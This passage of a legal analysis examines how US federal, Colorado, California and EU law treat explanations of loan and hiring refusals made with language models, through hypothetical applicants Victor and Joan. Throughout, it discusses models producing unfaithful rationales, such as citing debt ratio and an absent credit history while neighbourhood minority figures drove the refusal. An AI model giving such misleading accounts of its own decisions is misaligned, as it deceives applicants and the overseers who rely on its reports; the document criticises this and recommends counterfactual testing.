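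Lakemont's model is probably a judgmental system under the regulation, even though it turns text into a decision without human thought, because nobody developed or validated it on Lakemont's past borrowers. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that even an automated system is judgmental if it fails the statistical test. It also points out that the test exists only to decide how a lender may take an applicant's age into account. The drafters were not trying to decide how to explain a machine's decisions, and the comment on judgmental systems refers to "the person making the decision".

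Suppose Lakemont copies the model's first reason, debt-to-income ratio, into Victor's notice. Its lawyers could reasonably argue that Lakemont "actually considered" the ratio, because it was in the prompt and the model processed and cited it. The figure of 44% is also correct and exceeds the written ceiling of 43%. They could add that lenders have long relied on underwriters' own accounts of their decisions, although people can also be wrong about what influenced them. An underwriter doesn't have to prove that she would have approved the loan at 38%, and a stricter standard for software would discourage lenders from using it even where it decides more consistently than people do.

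The argument would be stronger if the model had written its reasons before its decision, because Lakemont could then describe those reasons as the consideration itself.

This argument treats every factor in the prompt as one that Lakemont "actually considered". Lakemont could then cite Victor's income, the loan amount, the loan's purpose or the loan-to-value ratio, and each notice would be equally lawful. The word "principal" would have no effect. The regulation requires the main reasons for the refusal, so a cited factor must have contributed to the refusal.

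The Shapley calculation shows how little the debt ratio contributed. It counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and compares Victor with an applicant who has a 38% ratio and lives in the other part of the city. We assume the model would approve that applicant.

| Debt ratio | Neighbourhood figures | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | Other part of the city | Approve (0) |
| 44% | Other part of the city | Approve (0) |
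| 38% | Victor's | Refuse (1) |
| 44% | Victor's | Refuse (1) |

Raising the ratio doesn't change the decision in either neighbourhood, so the ratio's Shapley value is 0. Changing the neighbourhood turns an approval into a refusal at either ratio, so the neighbourhood's Shapley value is 1.

The comparison with human underwriters is also weaker than it looks, because Lakemont can rerun its model's decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with the decision of an underwriter or the judge. A lender that could easily have checked a reason but did not would struggle to argue that it described the reason accurately. Skipping the check is harder to excuse given the experiments on hiring and lending, in which models often failed to mention influences that had changed their decisions.

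Credit history, the model's second reason, fails even on the lenient reading because the prompt didn't include it and nobody at Lakemont considered or scored it.

On balance, a model's rationale cannot count as the "factors actually considered" just because the model wrote it. The lender can use the rationale as a source of possible reasons, test whether each one affected the decision, and include those that pass in the notice. This test is still needed when the model writes its reasons before deciding, because the neighbourhood figures could still affect the decision directly.

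The loan officer only signed off on the model's refusal, so Victor's application failed at the model's stage and, under the comment on combined systems, the reasons come from the model. Lakemont would have a better defence if the officer had reviewed the file and refused the loan because the 44% ratio exceeded the ceiling. The ratio would then be the actual reason for a human decision.

### When the real reason is not on the list

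Lakemont's prompt made an inaccurate notice more likely because it limited the model to nine numbered grounds, none of which mentions neighbourhoods. The model could have chosen "other", but it picked two familiar reasons.

Printed forms can cause the same problem. The CFPB's sample notice has a checklist of common reasons, such as an insufficient number of credit references, and space to add others. Under the comments on the form, "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed" is not enough if the lender's actual reason is not on the list. The stated reason must also be precise, so a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references".

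A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983). A finance company had told a car buyer that his credit references were insufficient. The court found this explanation inadequate because the company had more specific objections to his credit history, which the standard phrase did not convey.

By this standard, even the word "neighbourhood" might be too vague for Victor's notice. Lakemont would need to find out which of the area's two figures mattered, its relative income or its minority percentage. If it was the minority percentage, an accurate notice would also be evidence of unlawful discrimination. Lakemont would then have to stop using that figure and decide the application again, because giving Victor a different reason would not solve the problem.

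### The CFPB's circulars and what binds without them

In Circular 2022-03 (May 2022), the CFPB explained that a lender has to give specific reasons for denying credit even when its model is too complex for it to understand. Circular 2023-03 (September 2023) adds that a lender cannot use the sample checklist if the reasons on it are inaccurate or too broad.

According to the 2023 circular, if a model rejects a credit applicant because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that people in that profession will earn less. The circular also says that if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

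The CFPB now marks Circular 2023-03 as archived, but this has limited effect on lenders' duties. The circular was a policy statement that, by its own terms, imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. Most of its argument comes from ECOA, Regulation B and the official comments, which all remain in force.

ECOA also protects lenders that follow the official comments in good faith, which gives lenders a practical reason to treat the comments as rules. Now that Circular 2023-03 is archived, a lender might argue that the circular's examples about professions and shopping no longer reflect the CFPB's view. The lender would still have to explain how "insufficient projected income" accurately describes a penalty for being a musician, for example.

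Consumer advocates and researchers still describe the duty this way. The National Consumer Law Center wrote in August comments to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that federal law already requires lenders to explain refusals they make with AI (NCLC, 2026). FinRegLab likewise says that lenders using machine learning must already provide specific and accurate notices.

A lender that sends a wrong reason may try to rely on Regulation B's exception for inadvertent errors. The exception covers mechanical, electronic and clerical errors that happen despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them, and the lender must correct the notice as soon as it finds the error. A printing fault could qualify, but it is doubtful that an unfaithful rationale would. Unfaithfulness is a known weakness of language models, so a lender that never tested for it would struggle to show that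 its procedures were reasonable.

### How long Lakemont must keep the reasons

Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep its records for 25 months for consumer loans and usually 12 months for business loans, counted from when it notifies the applicant. According to the CFPB's text of the rule, these records include the application, the notice, the statement of reasons, any other recorded information the lender used to evaluate the application, and any written complaint in which the applicant alleges a violation.

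This rule probably covers Victor's prompt because the prompt contains the facts on which the model based its decision. It probably also covers the model's two-line reply, since the loan officer relied on it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a rationale that nobody read, but storing one costs almost nothing.

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, a lender with a computerised system does not need to keep a paper copy of a notice if it can reproduce the information promptly. This works for a scorecard, which gives the same file the same points every time. But a language model may write different reasons on a second run, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Lakemont should therefore store the original text.

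The 25 months may also be too short for Lakemont's own purposes, because Victor has five years to sue under ECOA and Lakemont would want the prompt and the output if he did. In an individual suit, he could recover his actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

### Enforcement and supervision since 2025

Both states and federal agencies can enforce these duties. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used an AI model in its lending decisions. The state mainly alleged discrimination, but it also alleged that Earnest had sent some rejected applicants notices that did not accurately state the reasons. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the notices broke the law. The case does show that a regulator investigating a model for bias may also check whether the lender's notices match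 how it made its decisions.

At the federal level, the CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B remove the "effects test", which allowed disparate impact claims against lenders. Lenders must still give specific reasons for denying credit, and a lawsuit filed in October 2026 over the amendments should not change that, because Congress put the duty in the Act itself. The amendments may make accurate reasons more useful to applicants. If Victor can no longer rely on the overall effect of Lakemont's practices, he needs evidence of why it refused him, and the notice is the first evidence he will see.

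An accurate notice can still hide discrimination. In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS. A lender could truthfully cite "length of employment" even if that factor mainly excluded one group. Regulation B would not require the notice to explain that connection, so regulators need to examine the model's factors as well as the lender's notices.

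The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance for its examiners on November 4. The guidance, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the OCC's term for the technology. It creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are to look more closely at uses with more serious consequences, and banks must still follow existing law. A national bank in Lakemont's position therefore has the same duty to state accurate reasons as before.

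Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework for not addressing the risk that a model will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. Its director of AI, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible", according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

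Federal law already comes close to guaranteeing an explanation, so the call for audits is the more useful proposal. Lakemont can give every rejected applicant a clear explanation at almost no cost. An examiner who reads only the letters will find specific, familiar reasons and may see nothing wrong. To find the error in Victor's notice, the examiner would have to ask Lakemont for evidence that the debt ratio affected the decision.

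Banks have little official guidance on what that evidence should be. For years they followed SR 11-7 when testing their models, but it was written for conventional statistical models. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that the 2026 replacement, SR 26-2, rightly dropped a framework that did not suit language models but should have put something in its place. Examiners can still ask a bank to justify its use of a model, and the bank will have to work out for itself how to show that its stated reasons are the actual ones.

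## Explaining adverse outcomes in Colorado and California from January 2027

On January 1, 2027, Colorado and California will begin applying new rules to software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. In Colorado, an employer that rejects someone with the help of such software will have to send that person a notice afterwards, which New York City does not require. It is still unsettled how much detail about the reasons the notice must include.

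Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The 2024 law would have required deployers to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new act requires only a description of the decision and of the tool's role in it, but the Attorney General has proposed a rule that would restore the requirement to disclose principal reasons. To see how much depends on that rule, suppose that Joan lives in Denver, Carrow rejects her for a job there in January 2027, and the house Victor wants to buy is also in Colorado.

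### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

The act applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision in employment, lending, housing or several other fields. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

Carrow's and Lakemont's models both seem to meet this test. Joan's score of 58 kept her from an interview, and Lakemont's loan officer signed off on the refusal that the model recommended. Giving the score only a third of the weight might take Carrow outside New York City's law, but probably not outside Colorado's, since a factor with that much weight is hardly trivial. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools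 fall outside the act when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

The Attorney General's August 2026 draft rules contain nearly the opposite presumption. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if, for example, the tool scored the person, the decision-maker reviewed the score, and the decision was consistent with it. A deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

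In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the revised draft of October 6 keeps the presumption but lists evidence that can rebut it, such as an independent review of substantial information or a hard cut-off that the deployer applies consistently. Crenshaw still objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds.

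That can happen, but only the deployer has evidence of how its staff decided, so it seems reasonable to make the deployer produce it. Lakemont, for example, could argue that its 43% ceiling would have barred Victor whatever the model recommended. But the model approves the same loan at 44% in another part of the city. Unless loan officers reverse those approvals, Lakemont does not apply its ceiling consistently, and its argument fails.

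### Uses of a language model that the act leaves out

Several exclusions matter for language models because they concern summarising, drafting and conversation, which these models do most often.

| What the model does | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| Scores Joan's résumé and adds that she lacks recent PayLine experience | Yes. The score affects the outcome. |
| Writes a neutral summary of the résumé for a recruiter, with no score or judgment | Probably not, if Carrow uses the tool solely to summarise. |
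| Drafts a rejection letter after a recruiter has decided without any tool | No. The act excludes drafting tools and the communication of decisions. |
| Tells a recruiter, who has pasted the résumé into a general chatbot, whether to interview Joan | Probably yes, since the recruiter intends to use the answer in a hiring decision. |

It is unclear whether New York City's rule covers the neutral summary, but Colorado's act mostly settles the question in the employer's favour. One clause excludes any tool that a person uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A separate clause about summaries is narrower and applies only if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A summary that opened with Joan's employment gap might sway the recruiter, but Carrow would rely on the broader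 clause.

The chatbot exclusion applies only if nobody configured or intended the chatbot for use in such decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. An employer therefore cannot rely on the chatbot company's policy if its recruiters ask the chatbot whom to interview.

Because the act excludes drafting, it does not apply if a recruiter rejects Joan unaided and then asks a model to write the reasons, even though the model may invent them. But if a covered tool influenced the decision, Carrow owes Joan the notice whether a person or a model drafts it.

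### What the notice must contain

Under the act, the deployer must send a notice within 30 days of the decision. The notice must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and include instructions for getting more information. That information consists of the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

Carrow could probably satisfy the act by telling Joan that it did not select her for an interview, that an automated system scored her application, and that a recruiter reviewed the score. It would not have to mention PayLine or the gap.

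The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require much more:

- The notice must state the principal reasons "with specificity". A reference to internal standards or policies is not enough.
- If a reason rests on a score, the notice must disclose the score and the personal data behind it.
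- If a reason rests on an inference about the person, the notice must identify the inference and the data behind it.
- If one fact led to automatic denial, the notice must name it.
- The description of the decision, the tool's role and the principal reasons must be accurate.

Under these rules, an accurate letter would tell Joan that she scored 58, that Carrow interviews applicants who score 70 or more, and that a fourteen-month gap in her employment lowered her score the most. She could then explain the gap, or ask a lawyer whether Carrow is allowed to penalise it.

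The rule on inferences would be hard to follow with a language model. The model may have treated the gap as a sign of outdated skills or poor commitment, or it may have lowered the score without drawing any conclusion that a person could put into words. Carrow can measure the gap's effect by removing it, but that does not reveal what the model inferred.

The draft's standard of specificity is also fairly easy to meet, since it accepts "credit score and length of employment". Carrow might meet it with "your employment history", which is true but covers both PayLine and the gap. Joan would not know which of them had kept her from getting the interview.

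Victor gains less from these rules because federal law already entitles him to accurate reasons. Colorado's act lets a lender use its federal credit notice to comply with both laws if the notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Under the August draft, the lender would have to add information about the tool and Victor's rights, and send the notice within 30 days of the decision.

But if Victor asked, the August draft would entitle him to the specific personal data that Lakemont used, including all model inputs that pertain to him. If that covers the neighbourhood figures in the prompt, he would learn that Lakemont gave its model the percentage of his neighbours who belong to minorities. This would not prove that the figure affected the decision, but it would give him and his lawyer a better question to ask than anything in the model's rationale.

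### Whether the model's rationale can supply the reasons

Under the August draft, a deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for an output's influence does not comply. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

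This would put pressure on vendors of conventional scoring software, but a vendor of language models can easily produce a reason for every output. The vendor could point to "Lacks recent hands-on experience with PayLine" and say that its product complies. That reason is specific, and a recruiter can confirm it from the résumé.

It should still fail the accuracy requirement, because the gap lowered Joan's score far more than PayLine did. As with federal credit notices, the deployer needs evidence beyond the rationale.

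A deployer may depend on its vendor for this evidence. The act excuses gaps in the information about the tool and its data if the developer failed to supply it. That excuse does not appear in the clause about describing the decision and the tool's role, and the draft attaches the principal reasons to that clause. Developers must give deployers the information reasonably needed to write their notices, but may withhold trade secrets.

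Under the draft, a developer "should" include instructions, as appropriate, for finding the primary factors behind a specific output. The draft does not specify what counts as a sound method. A vendor could supply tested instructions for changing one fact and rerunning the file, or tell customers to read the model's rationale. Carrow should find out which its vendor does before signing the contract.

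A court could also reasonably find that the Attorney General cannot require principal reasons at all, because the legislature included that requirement in the 2024 law and left it out of the new one. It could just as reasonably find the opposite, because the act leaves the specific elements of these notices to rulemaking and states that people should receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions.

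### Meaningful human review

Even if the principal-reasons rule disappears, the act contains another provision that depends on the model's actual factors. After an adverse outcome, a person may ask for *meaningful human review* and reconsideration, which the deployer must offer to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
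- have training for the review and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors that produced it.

The deployer can meet the last condition without revealing source code or model weights. But if Joan asks for a review and Carrow gives the reviewer only her résumé, the 58 and the sentence about PayLine, even a trained, independent and conscientious reviewer would not know that the gap was the main factor. Carrow would have given the reviewer an explanation without the information the act requires.

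The August draft would add that the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision, and that automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review. This appears to stop Carrow from asking the model for another explanation and giving it to the reviewer. The draft does allow a deployer to correct a faulty tool and repeat the decision. Carrow would have to answer Joan within 45 days, with reasons specific to her evidence, and keep both a record of what the reviewer saw and a written justification for the result.

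Joan's right to correct her data would not help her, because her dates are accurate and the act does not require Carrow to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

### Records and enforcement

For at least three years after the decision, a deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The act lists version identifiers and changelogs as examples. It does not mention prompts, outputs or rationales, but without Joan's score and the recruiter's note, Carrow could hardly show that it described the tool's role correctly.

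Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must generally give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A deployer that sent a wrong reason could use that time to send a corrected notice, if it can find out the right reason. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of a full-time employee, so the department is unlikely to examine many notices.

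Joan cannot sue under the act, but she can still sue under anti-discrimination law. Her lawyers could then use a false reason in Carrow's notice as evidence of pretext.

A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has caused some confusion about whether Colorado will enforce the law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued in April. The suit challenged the 2024 law, which the legislature repealed and replaced in May, so the suspension should not automatically apply to the new law. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Deployers should check for a new court order but not count on one.

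### What survives of the draft rules

The Attorney General must adopt rules by January 1, but no final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. It is therefore uncertain whether deployers will have to state principal reasons.

Crenshaw's comments show that the October draft would still require deployers to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, and to give people their scores on request. Crenshaw wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources, and argues that people could use their scores to work out how a model operates and commit fraud. That argument applies better to a fraud detector than to Carrow's screening tool, because telling Joan that she scored 58 reveals very little about how to deceive the tool.

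Businesses have a stronger case on timing. AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade group, reported one member's estimate that compliance for adverse employment decisions alone would take four to six months and cost over $200,000. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* describes technology and banking groups making similar complaints at the October 26 hearing. The Attorney General has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

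The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups called the rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. For example, Carrow could present the recruiter's note on Joan, "Agree, PayLine too long ago", as evidence of independent judgment to rebut the presumption of material influence, even though the recruiter was only agreeing with the model's sentence.

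### California's rules on access and on hiring records

California's new rules come from its privacy law and apply to fewer businesses and tools than Colorado's do. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules cover a for-profit company only if it passes a size or data threshold, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. The tool must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without *human involvement*. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

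Suppose Joan had applied in Los Angeles. Carrow's tool is probably covered by the rules if the recruiter only read the model's sentence and agreed, but probably not if the recruiter studied her résumé and could have interviewed her despite her score of 58. An unfaithful rationale also makes it doubtful that the recruiter knew how to interpret the score.

If the tool is covered, Joan could ask how it processed her information to produce the output, what the output was and how Carrow used it. This right of access comes closer than Colorado's act to requiring an explanation of what caused the score, but she has to request it. The PayLine sentence would be a poor answer because it misdescribes how the model arrived at 58.

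Carrow must also let her opt out of the tool or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to perform the job and that work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Carrow would need evidence that its tool meets these conditions, and a heavy penalty for time spent caring for a parent would weaken its case.

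Victor would probably gain little from these rules, even though they list lending, because California's privacy law largely exempts personal information that lenders handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

A separate set of California rules, the Civil Rights Council's employment discrimination regulations, has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The rules apply even when the software only facilitates a human decision about employment. They cover data the employer used in the system, data that resulted from it, and data used to customise it for that employer. For Joan, this should include the résumé, the score and the model's sentence, and probably Carrow's prompt.

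The regulations do not require Carrow to write down a reason or to check the one the model wrote, but they make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. If Joan sued in the third year, Carrow would still have to hold the file her expert needs.

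## Logs and explanations under European Union law

Three EU laws affect how an employer or lender must explain a decision made with a language model. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to information about automated decisions. A new Consumer Credit Directive entitles borrowers to an explanation of how a lender assessed them.

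Most of the AI Act's duties for employers and lenders will not start until December 2027. The GDPR already applies, and in 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted it in a way that makes an unfaithful rationale unlikely to comply. To see how these laws apply together, suppose that Joan applied for the job in Rotterdam and that Victor applied for his mortgage to Lakemont's sister company in Ireland. The prompts, scores and rationales are the same as before.

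### What the AI Act requires of a deployer

The Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* AI systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. These include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing people's creditworthiness, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry.

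The Act divides its duties between the deployer and the *provider*, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed. Carrow's software vendor would normally be the provider. But if Carrow used a general-purpose chatbot to score candidates, Carrow would be both provider and deployer under Article 25 and would have to meet both sets of duties.

| Duty | What it produces | Does it include a reason for one decision? |
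|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | A record of events while the system runs | No |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | A manual from the provider | No, but it may describe how to find one |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | A trained person who can overrule the system | Not in writing |
| Informing people (Article 26(11)) | A notice that the deployer uses the system | No |
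| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | A description of the risks to groups of people | No |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | An explanation for a person who asks for one | Yes |

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. These logs are meant to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a street, the article sets out what the logs must at least include, such as the time of each use and the people who checked a match. It has no such list for hiring or credit.

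A log entry for Joan might therefore contain only the time, the model version, her file number, the score of 58 and the words "not advanced". This would show that the model scored her, but not why she got 58. A more detailed log would also store the prompt and the sentence about PayLine. It would be good evidence that the model wrote the sentence, but no evidence that the sentence is faithful.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If Carrow rents its model, the vendor may control some of the logs, so the contract should specify who keeps which logs.

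The instructions for use come closer to supplying a reason. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain that output. A vendor could supply a tested method for explaining outputs or simply refer Carrow to the model's rationale. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) point out in *The Right to Explanation* that no clear standard yet defines a meaningful explanation, although European standards bodies are working on technical standards for the Act.

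*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a short document to each explanation that describes its limits. For Joan's rationale, the card might state that the model writes the sentence after the score and, in tests, often omitted employment gaps. A recruiter who read the card would at least know to check for gaps.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must be able to interpret the output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. The Act does not require them to write down why they agreed with an output. If Carrow's recruiter sees only the 58 and the PayLine sentence, she cannot interpret the score correctly, however well Carrow has trained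 her.

The duty to inform people applies widely but requires little detail. As Wendehorst and Dorffner explain, it applies even when the system only assists with a decision, and even when the decision has no serious effects. Joan would learn that Carrow used a high-risk system to assess her, which would let her ask for an explanation.

The rights impact assessment applies to Lakemont but probably not to Carrow. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. Lakemont's assessment would not mention Victor, but a careful author would have to ask why the prompt includes the percentage of minority residents in an area, which could prevent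 the unlawful refusal.

That leaves Article 86, the only one of these duties that gives a person a reason for a particular decision.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

All six duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week before that date. For Annex III systems, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027. Those sections contain Articles 6 to 27, which include the duties on logs, instructions, oversight, notices and impact assessments.

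Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 because the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, makes no exception for it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. The amending regulation's recitals, which give the reasons for its changes, attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, and do not mention Article 86.

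On the face of it, then, Joan can already ask Carrow for an explanation. Carrow could raise two objections.

One objection to Joan's relying on Article 86 is that it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, does not apply yet. Joan could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", so a court can identify them from the list.

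The stronger objection is based on Article 111(2), which exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III starts to apply in December 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. The Act counts deployers as operators. Every screening tool in use today predates December 2027, so on a literal reading Article 86 does not yet bind any of their deployers. On that reading, Carrow could keep its present tool after that date without owing anyone an explanation under the Act.

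Joan could answer that the exemption was meant for product rules. Recital 39 describes it as a grace period in which companies can keep selling an existing type of system without further requirements or certification, which has little to do with the rights of the people a system assesses. The legislators could also easily have listed Article 86 with the other articles if they had wanted to delay it.

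Carrow probably has the better argument on the wording, since the exemption refers to the whole regulation. But the exemption may not last long for a language model. A significant design change after December 2027 would end it, and vendors often replace the underlying model with a newer one, which could well count as such a change.

If Joan is right, Carrow would owe her an explanation more than a year before it had to tell her about the tool, and before its vendor had to supply proper instructions. A person may suspect that a company used a high-risk system but be unable to prove it. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the company should then have to give some account of how it reached its decision, provided there are objective signs that it used one. These signs may include how common such systems are in the industry.

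Enforcement is also uncertain. The Act sets EU-wide fines for deployers who breach their duties under Article 26, but not for breaches of Article 86. A person could claim damages, but Wendehorst and Dorffner expect the loss to be mainly a reduced chance of successfully challenging the decision, which is hard to value in money.

### What the GDPR already requires

These dates don't affect the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

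Article 15(1)(h) adds a right of access, which lets a person subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and recitals are not binding in the way articles are.

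Carrow and Lakemont might say that neither of their decisions was solely automated, because a recruiter agreed with Joan's score and a loan officer signed Victor's refusal. In December 2023, the Court of Justice made this defence much harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored an applicant whom a lender then refused. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to give the applicant an explanation would fall only on the lender, which would lack the necessary information held by the agency.

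The same reasoning should apply when one company both runs the model and makes the decision. Carrow's recruiters advance candidates "at 70 or above", so Joan's score of 58 determined the outcome, and Lakemont's loan officer only signed what the model recommended. The result would be different if the officer had studied Victor's file and reached her own conclusion. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if she has the training and authority to depart from the system's proposal. According to a widely held view, she must also be able to examine the individual case.

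If Article 22 applies, Carrow needs one of the three exceptions before it can use the score this way. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Austria's credit laws provide one for lenders there. An employer has no obvious equivalent, so it would have to show that automated screening is necessary for the employment contract, or that candidates consented freely, which is doubtful when refusing might cost them the job.

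The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported in August 2026 that negotiations on them were continuing.

### "Actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what a company must disclose. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing inadequate. CK wanted to know how the assessment had reached that result.

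The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in enough detail for the person to see what the company did with her data. The explanation must let her understand the decision and challenge it. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

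A company also cannot cite trade secrets to refuse outright. It must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

This goes further than some national courts had. Górski describes a 2023 ruling in which an Amsterdam appeals court required a company to disclose only the weights that its system gave to factors across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Górski notes that such weights can mislead, because a model may give income half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case. In *SCHUFA*, the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had already argued that a company should explain both its method and "the reasons for a certain result", as quoted by the research programme AlgoSoc.

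The word "actually" is the important one for a language model's rationale. Lakemont's sister company would fail this test if it sent Victor the model's two reasons, because the model never had his credit history and his debt ratio did not affect the result.

Joan's sentence is harder to judge because it is true: her old PayLine experience did lower her score by five points. But Joan would not learn from it that Carrow's model used her employment dates, or that they lowered her score by sixteen points. She therefore could not understand how Carrow used her data or challenge the penalty for the gap.

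Carrow could reasonably argue that "procedure and principles" refers only to its general method. It could then describe its prompt, the 70-point threshold and the kinds of data in a résumé, without mentioning what affected Joan's score. That description would be accurate, but it would apply equally to every candidate, so it would give Joan nothing specific to contest.

A language model's score is also difficult to explain because nobody wrote down the principles by which the model scores a résumé. Carrow cannot look them up, and a fresh rationale from the model would be another unchecked account. Carrow can instead follow the Court's suggestion and explain how different data would have changed the result. It can tell Joan that she would have scored 74 without the gap and 63 with recent PayLine experience. The Court presented this as one suitable method and did not require it, but it is hard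 to think of a better one for a model without written principles.

Carrow normally has one month to answer Joan's request. If it has kept the prompt and the model is still available, it can easily run a few tests in that time.

### Consumer loans and mortgages

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. A directive takes effect mainly through national law, so a borrower's exact rights depend on the country.

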